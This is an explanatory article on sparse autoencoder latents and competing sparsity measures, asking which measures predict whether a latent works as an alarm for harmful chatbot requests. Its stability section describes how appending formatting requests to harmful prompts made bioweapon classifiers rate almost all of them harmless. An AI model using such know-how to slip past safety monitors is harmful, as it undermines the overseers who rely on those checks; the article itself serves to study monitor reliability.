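# How the choice of sparsity measure changes conclusions about which neural network features can be monitored

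## What does it mean to monitor a feature?

To produce an output, a neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers called activations. Interpretability researchers search these numbers for recognisable properties of the input, such as a sentence being in French, a piece of code having a bug, or a user wanting help with something dangerous. They call such a property a feature when a number or combination of numbers seems to represent it. Many features are sparse, which roughly means that they are active on few inputs, and researchers often assume that sparse features are easier to understand and therefore easier to monitor. But "sparse" has several definitions, from both neuroscience and machine learning, and ranking the same features using two of them can produce opposite orders.

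A chatbot operator might find a number inside the model that stays at zero in most conversations and rises on requests for help with poisons, burglary or malware. If the twenty conversations with the highest values were all harmful requests, the operator would naturally set a threshold and raise an alarm whenever the number passed it. But those conversations show only what raises the number, not whether other harmful requests leave it at zero. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) uses much the same example to explain this problem.

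In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported on an attempt to build this kind of alarm. Their detector read a single latent (one entry in a learned re-coding of the model's activations) and could not separate harmful from harmless prompts, even on its own training examples. An ordinary linear classifier on the full activations separated them almost perfectly, so the information was in the model but the single latent captured it poorly. This was one task on one model, but it is a reason not to trust a feature just because it looks right. A 2024 report on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread described features for deception and bioweapons in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, but cautioned against reading much into their existence, because a model can have a feature for lying without itself lying.

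### The activation matrix

The activation matrix $Z$ contains the values of $K$ of a network's internal numbers on $N$ inputs, with a row for each input and a column for each number. A unit is any single number that one can read out on each input, and $z_{ij}$ is the activity of unit $j$ on input $i$. In a language model, an input is usually one token (a word or piece of a word) together with the text before it. For an alarm on whole prompts, one can take the highest value over all the tokens, which Smith and colleagues found generally worked best.

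Monitoring a unit means tracking its activations on new inputs. This requires a rule for when the unit counts as active, and there is no standard rule. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) count any value above zero as active. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) count a value as active only if it exceeds the unit's mean over the training data, so fewer of the same values qualify.

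The natural candidates for monitoring are the network's own neurons, the individual numbers that its layers compute. But a single neuron often responds strongly to several apparently unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. A neuron that fires on both malware requests and recipes would be a poor alarm for malware. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions in the space of activations. Each neuron then takes part in many features. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, so superposition works best when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at once. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), still classes superposition as a hypothesis. Polysemantic neurons don't prove it, because polysemanticity can arise even in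 a network with enough neurons for all its features.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find better columns. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Given a vector of activations $x$, the encoder computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

and the decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from the result:

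$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The code $f(x)$ has far more entries than $x$, none of them negative and most of them zero, because the function $\sigma$ cuts weak or negative values to zero. Each entry is a latent, and each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that one latent contributes to the reconstruction. Training typically minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f(x))$$

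where $S$ penalises codes with a lot of activity and $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts against reconstruction error. Nothing in this loss mentions harmful requests or any other property. A latent is therefore only a candidate feature, and somebody has to work out afterwards what it stands for.

SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. The early design uses an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' values, which gives training a usable gradient but also shrinks latents that should be strongly active. TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest values on each input. BatchTopK keeps the $nk$ largest values across a batch of $n$ inputs, so a complicated input can have more active latents than a simple one. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, sets values below it to zero, and penalises L0, the number of latents still active on the input.

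JumpReLU has the closest connection to detection. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) motivate it in *Jumping Ahead* with a latent whose raw value is high when its feature is present and low, but not always negative, when the feature is absent. A threshold of zero lets some of those low values through as false alarms. A higher threshold removes them and leaves strong activations at full size, but it could also remove weak activations that were correct.

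Pressure towards sparsity can also cause misses through what researchers call absorption. Barez and colleagues describe a latent for words starting with S that does not fire on "short", because a separate latent for "short" includes part of the S direction and fires instead. This makes the general latent an unreliable detector of its concept.

### A working definition of monitorability

Monitorability here means how reliably one unit's activity shows that a given property is present. (In AI safety, the word also means how well an overseer can catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) It has four measurable parts: precision, recall, stability and recovery. This is a working definition, and the field has no agreed score for it. Filus and Pokuciński find no consensus even on how to define or measure monosemanticity, the narrower question of whether a unit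 stands for a single concept.

Precision is the share of alarms that are right. Recall is the share of cases that raise an alarm. If $y = 1$ on inputs that have the property and the alarm goes off when unit $j$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, then

$$\text{precision} = P(y = 1 \mid z_j > \tau), \qquad \text{recall} = P(z_j > \tau \mid y = 1)$$

Suppose the chatbot operator labels 1,000 conversations and finds 50 harmful ones. The latent fires on 40 conversations, of which 36 are harmful. Its precision is 36/40, or 0.90, and its recall is 36/50, or 0.72. The 20 conversations with the highest activations could still all be harmful, so checking only those could hide the latent's errors. Lowering the threshold never reduces recall and usually reduces precision, but no threshold can separate harmful conversations from harmless ones when the SAE has set the latent to exactly zero on both.

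Measuring recall requires labels, so somebody has to decide what counts as harmful. Tian and colleagues avoid this by measuring sensitivity, the probability that a latent fires on new texts with the same meaning as those that activate it. They have a language model write such texts from the latent's activating examples, without any description of the latent, and count how often the latent fires on them. Sensitivity is a stand-in for recall, but it can be high when recall is low. For example, a latent that fires on every request for malware and on nothing else has a sensitivity near 1, but it would have poor recall as an alarm for harmful requests in general.

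Stability means that precision and recall hold up when the wording or source of the data changes. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at Anthropic trained classifiers to flag prompts related to bioweapons, some on SAE latents and some on raw activations (*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*). They noticed that one latent which counted towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, an accident of the synthetic training data. They then added three different endings to each of 300 harmful prompts, asking for things like an abstract, a word count or references. Both kinds of classifier now rated almost all of the 900 prompts harmless. The SAE classifiers combined many latents, so the result doesn't transfer directly to an alarm based on a single latent. But it shows that a classifier can be accurate on familiar data and still fail almost completely after a change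 that leaves the request just as harmful.

A feature is recovered if it appears again when the SAE is retrained from a different random start. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured recovery for individual latents. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, a small language model, and counted a latent as recovered in another run if that run had a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. On average, latents reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but few were near that average. Many reappeared in almost every run, while a smaller group almost never did. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that runs shared only 30% of their features, using a larger model and a dictionary eight times the size. They also found that TopK dictionaries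 depended more on the random start than L1 dictionaries at the same level of sparsity, so recovery depends on the method of enforcing sparsity as well as the amount.

Recovery is the least obvious part of the definition. A latent that appears in only one SAE can still be a good alarm there. But it is weak evidence that the model has such a feature, and the operator may lose the alarm when retraining the SAE.

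### What an interpretability score tests

Much of the evidence about sparse units concerns interpretability, which is usually scored automatically because a dictionary has too many latents for people to read through. In the standard pipeline, a language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes a short explanation of what they have in common. Another model then uses the explanation to predict the latent's activity on further text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) describes three forms of this test. In simulation, the model predicts the latent's value for every token, and the score is the correlation with the true values. In detection, the model judges whether anything in a passage fits the explanation. In fuzzing, it judges whether the marked tokens in a passage fit. The score for detection and fuzzing is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on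 passages where the latent fires and the accuracy on passages where it doesn't.

These scores can disagree about the same latent. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) compared them on 800 explanations and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between fuzzing and detection but only 0.44 between detection and simulation. One latent scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation.

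The test items can also reveal the answer. Chen looked at stored fuzzing runs for 500 latents of GPT-2 small, where 91% of the activating passages had the latent's peak on the middle token. Answering yes whenever the middle token was marked, without using the explanation, gave a balanced accuracy of 0.979, against 0.838 for the language models that did the scoring. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the pipeline's code, and if the marks on the negative passages are placed at random, the rule's score falls to 0.880. The language models don't seem to have relied on this cue, since they rarely followed it in the few items where it gave the wrong answer (16 for each scoring model). On passages cut at random places, one scorer reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. So explanations do carry information, but a high fuzzing score is weaker evidence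 of this than it appears.

A more basic problem for monitoring is that the score rarely reflects the latent's misses. The explanation comes from passages where the latent fires, often those where it fires hardest, and none of these are misses. The score also uses silent passages, but a random sample of them will rarely include a miss. Suppose one passage in 1,000 is a harmful request, and the latent fires on exactly half of those and on nothing else. Then about one silent passage in 2,000 is a miss. A sample of 100 silent passages will contain no misses about 95% of the time, so the latent can get a perfect score with a recall of 0.5.

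Published precision and recall figures for explanations also need careful interpretation. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports average precision of 0.85 and average recall of 0.64. These figures measure how well an explanation predicts when the latent fires, whereas an operator wants to know how well the latent detects the property. The recall of 0.64 means that the explanations missed about a third of the cases in which latents fired, mainly because they describe the strongest examples and leave out weaker ones. In an alarm built on such an explanation, the missed cases would be false alarms, so low recall for the explanation implies low precision for the latent.

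### Why sparsity stands in for monitorability

Measuring all four parts takes labelled data, reworded data and several trained SAEs, and the largest dictionaries have a million latents or more. Sparsity is easier to measure because it can be computed from the activation matrix alone, without labels or a language model judge. In a TopK SAE, the designer sets the number of latents active on each input in advance. There is also some reason to expect sparsity to be informative, since a unit that is active on few inputs has fewer opportunities to respond to many unrelated things.

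There are exceptions in both directions, though. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) found that latents active on more than a tenth of all tokens often track something real, such as the position of a word in its sentence or paragraph. A latent can also fire rarely because it misses most of the inputs it should fire on.

Sparsity can also be measured in several ways. One can count the active units in a row of the matrix or the active entries in a column, or measure how unevenly activity is spread along either. A unit that looks sparse on one measure can look dense on another. An operator needs to know which of these measures, if any, predicts that a latent will raise few false alarms, fire when it should, keep working when the wording changes and still be there after retraining. No published study appears to test all the measures against all four criteria.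 Existing studies each test one or two, often on different models, so any answer has to be pieced together from them.

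## How do the sparsity measures work, and when do they disagree?

Suppose an operator records three units on the same 1,000 inputs. Unit A has the value 1 on 50 inputs and 0 on the rest. Unit B has the value 0.1 on 190 inputs, 5 on 10, and 0 on the rest. Unit C has the value 1 on 950 inputs and 0 on the rest. C looks dense on most measures. Whether A or B is sparser depends on the measure, and one common measure gives A and C the same score.

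Most of the measures compute a single score from a list of $n$ numbers, $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Here the list is one column of the activation matrix, so $n$ is 1,000. The same formulas also work on a row, so the choice between rows and columns is separate from the choice of formula.

### Counting active values

The simplest approach is to count the values above zero. For $N$ inputs and $K$ units,

$$L_0(i) = \#\{\,j : z_{ij} > 0\,\}, \qquad p_j = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,i : z_{ij} > 0\,\}$$

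L0, the number of units active on one input, runs from 0 to $K$. Firing frequency, $p_j$, is the share of inputs on which unit $j$ is active and runs from 0 to 1. Counting the active cells of the matrix by row or by column gives the same total, so the average L0 equals the sum of all the firing frequencies, but it doesn't determine the frequency of any one unit. The simulations in *Beyond SAEs* (2026) vary how often individual features are active while keeping a target average of 60 active features. In the default setting, every feature is equally likely to be active. In other settings, a few features are active very often and most are rare.

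A, B and C have frequencies of 5%, 20% and 95%. B and C both count as dense under the 10% cut-off that Sun and colleagues use.

L0 counts the nonzero values and ignores their size. Doubling every value or making one enormous doesn't change the count, and a value barely above zero counts as much as a large one. Hurley and Rickard (2008), in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*, describe L0 as the traditional measure in much of mathematics but unsuited to most practical data for this reason. Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues (2016), in *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity*, add that slight noise on the zeros can distort the count dramatically. Raw activations in a language model are rarely exactly zero, which is why *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) uses other measures for them. SAE latents are less affected because most of them are exactly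 zero.

Weak activations are still a problem because the count depends on the threshold. With any threshold between 0.1 and 5, unit B's frequency drops from 20% to 1%, and B becomes sparser than A. In *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes*, Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) also found that higher thresholds made activity in a simulated visual cortex look sparser. Filus and Pokuciński's threshold, the unit's own mean, can make the count just as sensitive. B's mean is 0.069, so its weak values of 0.1 count as active. If those values were 0.06, they would fall below the new mean of 0.061, and B's frequency would be 1%.

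### Kurtosis

Kurtosis comes from statistics and measures how heavy the tails of a distribution are. If the values have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the excess kurtosis is

$$\kappa = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

Subtracting 3 from the kurtosis gives the normal distribution a score of zero. Kurtosis is used as a sparsity measure because a unit that is usually near zero and occasionally far above it has a heavy tail, which makes its kurtosis high.

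The formula has an odd consequence for a unit that is simply on or off. Let the unit be 1 on a share $p$ of inputs and 0 on the rest. Its mean is $p$ and its variance is $p(1-p)$. Active inputs lie $1-p$ above the mean and silent inputs lie $p$ below it, so the average fourth power of the distance from the mean is

$$p(1-p)^4 + (1-p)p^4 = p(1-p)\,[1-3p(1-p)]$$

Dividing by the squared variance and subtracting 3 gives

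$$\kappa = \frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)}$$

Swapping $p$ and $1-p$ leaves the kurtosis unchanged, so A, which is on for 5% of inputs, and C, which is off for 5%, both score about 15. Kurtosis measures distance from the mean, not from zero, and C is as far below its mean when it is off as A is above its mean when it is on.

The score is lowest at $p = 0.5$, where it equals −2. *The Statistical Meaning of Kurtosis and Its New Application* gives −2 as the lowest value possible for any distribution. The score crosses zero at about $p = 0.21$. The paper also states that skewed distributions always have heavier tails than the normal distribution, but an on/off unit with $p = 0.3$ is a counterexample, since it is skewed and has an excess kurtosis of −1.2.

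Maronidis and colleagues warn against using kurtosis on data with more than one peak. They describe it as suited to symmetric distributions with a single peak, and consider measures of this kind usable only when the dominant peak is at zero. Unit C doesn't meet that condition because its main peak is at 1. Even Unit A has a small second peak.

Kurtosis is also hard to estimate from a sample, because the fourth power gives extreme values so much weight. If one of unit A's 50 active values rises from 1 to 10 and the other 999 values in the sample stay the same, the unit's excess kurtosis jumps from 15 to 460. In *Robust Independent Component Analysis*, Baloch, Krim and Genton (2005) consider this sensitivity to outliers serious enough to need a different estimator. Independent component analysis separates mixed signals into independent sources, and has often used kurtosis to do it.

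The number of observations also limits how large a sample kurtosis can be, as Cox (2010) explains in *Speaking Stata*. The largest possible value comes from a unit that is active on exactly one input, for which the formula above gives about 95 on 100 inputs and 995 on 1,000. A very rare latent can therefore look ten times as sparse just because someone measured it on ten times as much data. For some heavy-tailed distributions, the true kurtosis is infinite, and the sample value tends to keep growing as the sample grows.

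Adding a constant to every value doesn't change kurtosis, and neither does multiplying every value by a nonzero constant, including -1. Changing the sign of only some values can change it, because the mean moves. Taking absolute values first can therefore change the score of a neuron with both positive and negative activations.

### The Treves–Rolls ratio and Hoyer sparseness

The Treves–Rolls ratio comes from neuroscience. Rolls and Tovee (1995) cared about sparseness because it helps to determine how many memories a network of neurons can store. The ratio is the squared mean activity divided by the mean squared activity:

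$$a = \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i\right)^2}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^2}$$

The measure $a$ equals 1 when all the values are the same, and falls to $1/n$ when only one of the $n$ values is non-zero, so a lower $a$ means greater sparsity. For an on/off unit, the mean and the mean square are both $p$, so $a = p$.

When the active values vary, $a$ is lower than the firing frequency. Let $m$ be the mean of the active values and $s$ their mean square. Over all inputs the mean is $pm$ and the mean square is $ps$, so

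$$a = \frac{p^2m^2}{ps} = \frac{p}{1+c^2}$$

where $c$ is the standard deviation of the active values divided by their mean. The ratio therefore combines how often a unit fires with how uneven its activations are. Unit B fires four times as often as A, but its active values are so uneven that $1 + c^2$ is 10.6. This brings $a$ down to 0.019, compared with 0.050 for A.

How much $a$ differs from firing frequency depends on the data. In *Beyond SAEs*, the simulated activation strengths follow a lognormal distribution with a spread of 0.25, for which $1 + c^2$ is only 1.06, so the two measures would rank the simulated features almost identically. With a spread of 2, the factor would be about 55, and the rankings could differ widely if the spread varied between features.

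A rescaled version, which *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* credits to Vinje and Gallant, turns the ratio around so that it runs from 0 for equal values to 1 for a single non-zero value:

$$S = \frac{1-a}{1-1/n}$$

Hoyer sparseness has the same range but a different origin. Hoyer (2004), in *Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints*, was working on a method that describes data, such as images of faces, as a sum of parts. The method usually gave sparse results but offered no way to control how sparse they were, so he introduced a measure that a user could fix in advance:

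$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n} - \lVert x\rVert_1 / \lVert x\rVert_2}{\sqrt{n}-1}$$

Here $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is the square root of the sum of squares. If no value is negative, $\lVert x\rVert_1$ is $n$ times the mean and $\lVert x\rVert_2$ is $\sqrt{n}$ times the root mean square. Their ratio is therefore $\sqrt{n}\sqrt{a}$, and substituting this into the formula gives

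$$H = \frac{\sqrt{n}-\sqrt{n}\sqrt{a}}{\sqrt{n}-1} = \frac{1-\sqrt{a}}{1-1/\sqrt{n}}$$

At a fixed $n$, Hoyer sparseness $H$ depends only on the Treves–Rolls ratio $a$ and rises as $a$ falls. These two measures and the rescaled Treves–Rolls ratio therefore rank non-negative units by sparsity in the same order, so reporting more than one of them does not provide an independent check of the ranking.

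The ratio and Hoyer sparseness can still disagree about averages. One layer might have two units with ratios of 0.01 and 0.81, and another might have two units with ratios of 0.36 each. The average ratio is 0.41 in the first layer and 0.36 in the second, which makes the second layer sparser. But with many inputs, Hoyer sparseness is close to $1-\sqrt{a}$, which averages 0.5 in the first layer and 0.4 in the second, so by that measure the first layer is sparser. This matters because papers often report one average for a whole layer. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026), for example, averages Hoyer sparseness over all of a network's hidden neurons.

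Hoyer scores are also hard to compare across samples of different sizes. A unit that is on for half its inputs scores 0.49 with six inputs and 0.30 with 1,000, even though $a$ is 0.5 in both cases.

Neither Hoyer's measure nor the Treves–Rolls ratio needs any value to be exactly zero. SAS's *Hoyer's sparseness measure* gives an example of six numbers, one of them 0.99 and the others between 0.02 and 0.08. Their Hoyer sparseness is 0.87, although all six are active by L0. In the Treves–Rolls ratio, the mean square equals the variance plus the squared mean, so $a$ depends only on the standard deviation relative to the mean. *A New Family of Poisson Non-negative Matrix Factorization Methods* (2026) uses Hoyer's measure but describes it as "arguably measuring skewness, rather than sparsity". Hoyer's formula is closer to a measure of relative spread than of skewness.

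Multiplying all the values by a constant leaves both measures unchanged. Hoyer's formula takes absolute values, whereas the Treves–Rolls formula assumes that activity is never negative. If positive and negative values cancel, the mean approaches zero and so does the Treves–Rolls ratio, which makes the unit look extremely sparse. *Creative destruction* gives a ratio of 0.64 for the standard normal distribution, which is correct only for absolute values, since the ratio for signed values would be 0.

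Hoyer sparseness is attractive as a training penalty because it is scale-invariant. Shrinking all the activations by the same factor lowers an L1 penalty but doesn't change Hoyer's measure. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) uses $1 - H$, calculated after subtracting a learned offset from each latent. The offset can change the result substantially. Subtracting 1 from unit C makes it −1 on 50 inputs and 0 on the other 950, which raises its Hoyer sparseness from 0.03 to 0.80, the same as A's. The higher score can make sense for monitoring, because an operator could use C by raising an alarm when it goes silent.

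### The Gini index

Economists developed the Gini index to measure inequality of wealth. To apply it to a unit, sort the absolute values from smallest to largest, so that $x_{(1)}$ is the smallest and $x_{(n)}$ the largest. Then

$$G = \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{n}(2k-n-1)\,x_{(k)}}{n\sum_{k=1}^{n}x_{(k)}}$$

The index is 0 when all the values are equal and $1 - 1/n$ when only one is non-zero. For an on/off unit it equals $1-p$, so A scores 0.95 and C scores 0.05. Rescaling the values or changing their signs does not affect the index.

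The Gini index weights each value by its rank, whereas the Treves–Rolls ratio and Hoyer's measure use squares, so weak activations contribute very little to them. Unit B's 190 weak values make up 28% of its total activity but less than 1% of its total squared activity. They barely affect its Hoyer sparseness, but they lower its Gini index to 0.935, just below A's. If the weak values were smaller than about 0.066, B would have the higher Gini index as well.

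### Where the rankings part

The table gives each unit's scores, with an extra column for unit A after one of its active values rises from 1 to 10.

| Measure | A | B | C | A with one value of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing frequency (lower is sparser) | 5% | 20% | 95% | 5% |
| Excess kurtosis | 15 | 94 | 15 | 460 |
| Treves–Rolls ratio (lower is sparser) | 0.050 | 0.019 | 0.950 | 0.023 |
| Rescaled Treves–Rolls | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.05 | 0.98 |
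| Hoyer sparseness | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.87 |
| Gini index | 0.950 | 0.935 | 0.050 | 0.957 |

Among the three original units, A is the sparsest by firing frequency and the Gini index, while B is the sparsest by kurtosis, the Treves–Rolls ratio and Hoyer's measure. B's ten strong activations account for almost all of its kurtosis, because each lies nearly ten standard deviations above the mean. A single outlier in unit A doesn't change its firing frequency and barely changes its Gini index, but it moderately changes Hoyer's measure and multiplies the kurtosis by 30.

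The measures disagree about A and B because the two units do behave differently. B fires often but rarely strongly. Its weak activations could be false alarms or faint but correct responses, and none of the scores can distinguish between the two. An operator who ranked units by Hoyer sparseness might not even notice that B has weak activations.

In *Inhibition benefits neural system identification*, Deng, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict how neurons in the visual cortex of mice respond to images. They then tested two ways of letting nearby units inhibit each other, one by subtraction and one by division. They compared each version with the original network on the sparsity of the connection weights, of each channel's activity over many images, and of all the activity on a single image. Each of these six comparisons covered ten random starts and was scored by kurtosis,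 the Gini index and Hoyer sparseness.

The Gini index and Hoyer sparseness agreed in all six comparisons on whether the change was statistically significant. Kurtosis gave a different result in three of them. For example, subtraction made channels' activity over many images significantly less sparse by Gini and Hoyer, but not by kurtosis. For activity on a single image, only kurtosis showed a significant drop in sparsity. The choice of measure affected the strength of the evidence in these networks, but all three measures agreed on the direction of change in every comparison.

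Similar names can also refer to different formulas. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* defines "lifetime sparsity" as the share of samples on which a neuron is inactive, while *Bidirectional generative adversarial representation learning for natural stimulus synthesis* uses the rescaled Treves–Rolls ratio for "lifetime sparseness". Unit A scores 0.95 on both measures. Unit B scores 0.80 on the first and 0.98 on the second, so it is less sparse than A by the first measure but sparser by the second.

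### Do formal criteria settle the choice?

Hurley and Rickard tried to choose between measures by asking how a good one should behave. They compared 15 measures against six criteria, most of them borrowed from the study of wealth inequality:

- **Robin Hood:** moving some activity from a larger value to a smaller one, without reversing their order, makes the list less sparse.
- **Scaling:** multiplying every value by the same positive constant changes nothing.
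- **Rising Tide:** adding the same positive constant to every value makes the list less sparse, unless all the values were equal to begin with.
- **Cloning:** joining the list to an exact copy of itself changes nothing.
- **Bill Gates:** once one value is large enough, raising it further makes the list sparser.
- **Babies:** adding a zero makes the list sparser.

The next table shows their results for four of the measures. The column for the Treves–Rolls ratio, which was not among the 15, follows from its formula.

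| Criterion | L0 | Kurtosis (their version) | Hoyer | Gini | Treves–Rolls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Scaling | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Rising Tide | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cloning | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| Bill Gates | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Babies | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |

The kurtosis column uses the usual version, which subtracts the mean first. Hurley and Rickard skip that step and divide the sum of fourth powers by the square of the sum of squares. Their version does separate A from C, with scores of 0.02 and 0.001. The usual version fails Rising Tide because adding a constant to every value doesn't change it. It also fails Babies, because adding a zero to unit C brings its frequency closer to one half and lowers its kurtosis. However, when Hurley and Rickard gradually switched off more values in an on/off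 list, their version hardly changed until the list was already very sparse.

In the 2008 version of the paper, the Gini index is the only one of the 15 measures to meet all six criteria. The journal version by Hurley and Rickard (2009) adds a second, the pq-mean, which divides one kind of average by another. One member of that family divides the mean by the root mean square and puts a minus sign in front, which is $-\sqrt{a}$. The Treves–Rolls ratio should therefore pass too, and it is easy to check that it does:

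- A Robin Hood transfer keeps the mean the same and lowers the mean square, so $a$ rises.
- Scaling cancels out of the ratio.
- Adding a constant raises the mean without changing the standard deviation, so $a$ rises.
- Cloning changes neither average.
- Adding a zero multiplies both the mean and the mean square by $n/(n+1)$, so $a$ falls by the same factor.
- Hurley and Rickard prove that any measure meeting Robin Hood and Scaling also meets Bill Gates.

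The Gini index and the Treves–Rolls ratio both meet all six criteria but rank A and B in opposite orders. Maronidis and colleagues construct a family of measures that meet the criteria, including the Gini index. The criteria can rule out some poor measures, but they leave many that disagree with each other.

The criteria also weren't designed for monitoring, and some matter much more than others for an alarm. Scaling is clearly useful. If every activation doubles and the operator doubles the threshold, the alarm goes off on exactly the same inputs, so the sparsity score shouldn't change. By the same reasoning, Rising Tide is the wrong requirement. Adding 1 to every activation and to the threshold also leaves every alarm unchanged, but Rising Tide requires the sparsity score to fall.

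The cloning criterion matters only when samples differ in size, as they may when someone compares published scores from different datasets. An operator comparing latents on the same million tokens can ignore it. *Sparse Activity and Sparse Connectivity in Supervised Learning* (2016) argues that a sparseness measure doesn't need to satisfy the criterion, and Hurley and Rickard accept that it is debatable for some applications. When they drew increasingly large samples from one distribution, Hoyer sparseness settled towards a stable value even though it fails the criterion.

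The Bill Gates criterion, which concerns one value growing very large, hardly affects an alarm, because a value already above the threshold raises the alarm however large it becomes. The Robin Hood criterion, which concerns transfers from a larger value to a smaller one, matters only if the transfer moves a value across the threshold, and even then it may make the alarm better or worse.

Babies is the most awkward of the six criteria. Under it, adding inputs on which the unit does not activate always makes the unit look sparser. Precision and recall stay the same if those inputs are harmless conversations, but recall falls if they are harmful conversations that the unit missed, even though the sparsity score improves.

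## Does it matter whether sparsity is counted over inputs or over units?

An operator who monitors one latent reads one column of the activation matrix, which holds that latent's activity over many inputs. But L0, the figure that SAE developers usually report, describes a row, which holds the activity of all the latents on one input. Neuroscientists use "lifetime sparseness" for how concentrated one unit's activity is over many inputs, and "population sparseness" for how concentrated the activity on one input is over many units.

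A code can be as sparse as possible in one direction and completely dense in the other. In each of these matrices, the rows are four inputs and the columns are four units:

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&1\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\\0&0&0&0\end{pmatrix}\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0&0\\0&1&0&0\\0&0&1&0\\0&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

All three have four active cells, so their average L0 is 1 and their average firing frequency is 25%. In $P$, every input activates the same single unit. That unit has a Treves–Rolls ratio of 1, the densest score, while every row scores 0.25, the sparsest score possible with four entries. $Q$ is the reverse, with all four units firing on the same single input. $R$ is sparse across both rows and columns. The ratio is undefined for empty rows and columns because it would divide zero by zero, which is why Berkes,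 White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, drop moments with no activity from their population scores.

$P$ is the worst of the three for monitoring, because its one active unit would trigger an alarm on every input and the others would never trigger one. Each unit in $Q$ could be a good detector of whatever distinguishes the first input, although four copies are no better than one. Yet population sparseness ranks $P$ above $Q$.

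### When the two directions agree

Berkes and colleagues state that average lifetime and population sparseness are identical when the units are statistically independent. Independence isn't quite enough, because the units also need to have similar distributions of activity. The units in matrix $P$ never vary, so they are trivially independent, but the two scores are still at opposite extremes.

In real neurons, sparsity counted over inputs often differs from sparsity counted over units. In *Statistics of visual responses in primate inferotemporal cortex to object stimuli*, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) recorded the responses of 674 neurons in two monkeys to 806 photographs of objects. The neurons were in inferotemporal cortex, an area involved in recognising objects. Measured by kurtosis, the responses of all the neurons to one photograph were typically sparser than the responses of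 one neuron to all the photographs. An earlier study of the same area, with far less data, had found no difference.

The main cause was that the neurons had different dynamic ranges, meaning that some varied much more than others over the whole set of images. A small calculation shows how this works. Suppose that every unit's activity follows a normal distribution with the same mean, so that each column has an excess kurtosis of 0. Half the units have a standard deviation of 1 and the other half have a standard deviation of 3. Activity on a single input is then a mixture of the two distributions, with an excess kurtosis of

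$$3\cdot\frac{(1^4+3^4)/2}{\left[(1^2+3^2)/2\right]^2}-3 = 3\cdot\frac{41}{25}-3 = 1.92$$

The rows look sparse only because some units are more active overall than others, even though no unit is selective. Berkes and colleagues reduce this problem by rescaling each unit's activity before computing population sparseness.

In some recordings, lifetime sparseness and population sparseness agree. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* reports simultaneous measurements from many neurons in the primary visual cortex (V1) of awake macaques. Population sparseness was comparable to lifetime sparseness, and a given image drove only about 0.5% of the neurons to at least half their maximum response. So lifetime sparseness can be a fair guide to population sparseness, but researchers have to check this for each system.

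### Four studies of visual cortex

Until about 2001, researchers often treated sparsity over inputs and sparsity over units as interchangeable. That year, Willmore and Tolhurst tested this assumption on several coding schemes modelled on biology, which turn natural images into the responses of a set of filters. They measured sparsity across units for each image using kurtosis, the Treves–Rolls ratio and activity sparseness (the share of units that are inactive), and sparsity across images for each unit using kurtosis.

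The three row measures agreed closely with one another, but lifetime kurtosis was uncorrelated with population sparseness, so the choice of axis mattered more in these codes than the choice of formula. Gabor-like filters, each of which responds to an edge or stripe of a particular orientation in one place, had high lifetime kurtosis but rather low population sparseness. Many researchers had assumed from the high kurtosis that these filters gave sparse rows. Principal components, the directions along which the images vary most, had the highest population sparseness. This is probably because natural images vary far more along the first few components than along the rest, so the same few filters dominate the response to almost every image, much as in matrix $P$.

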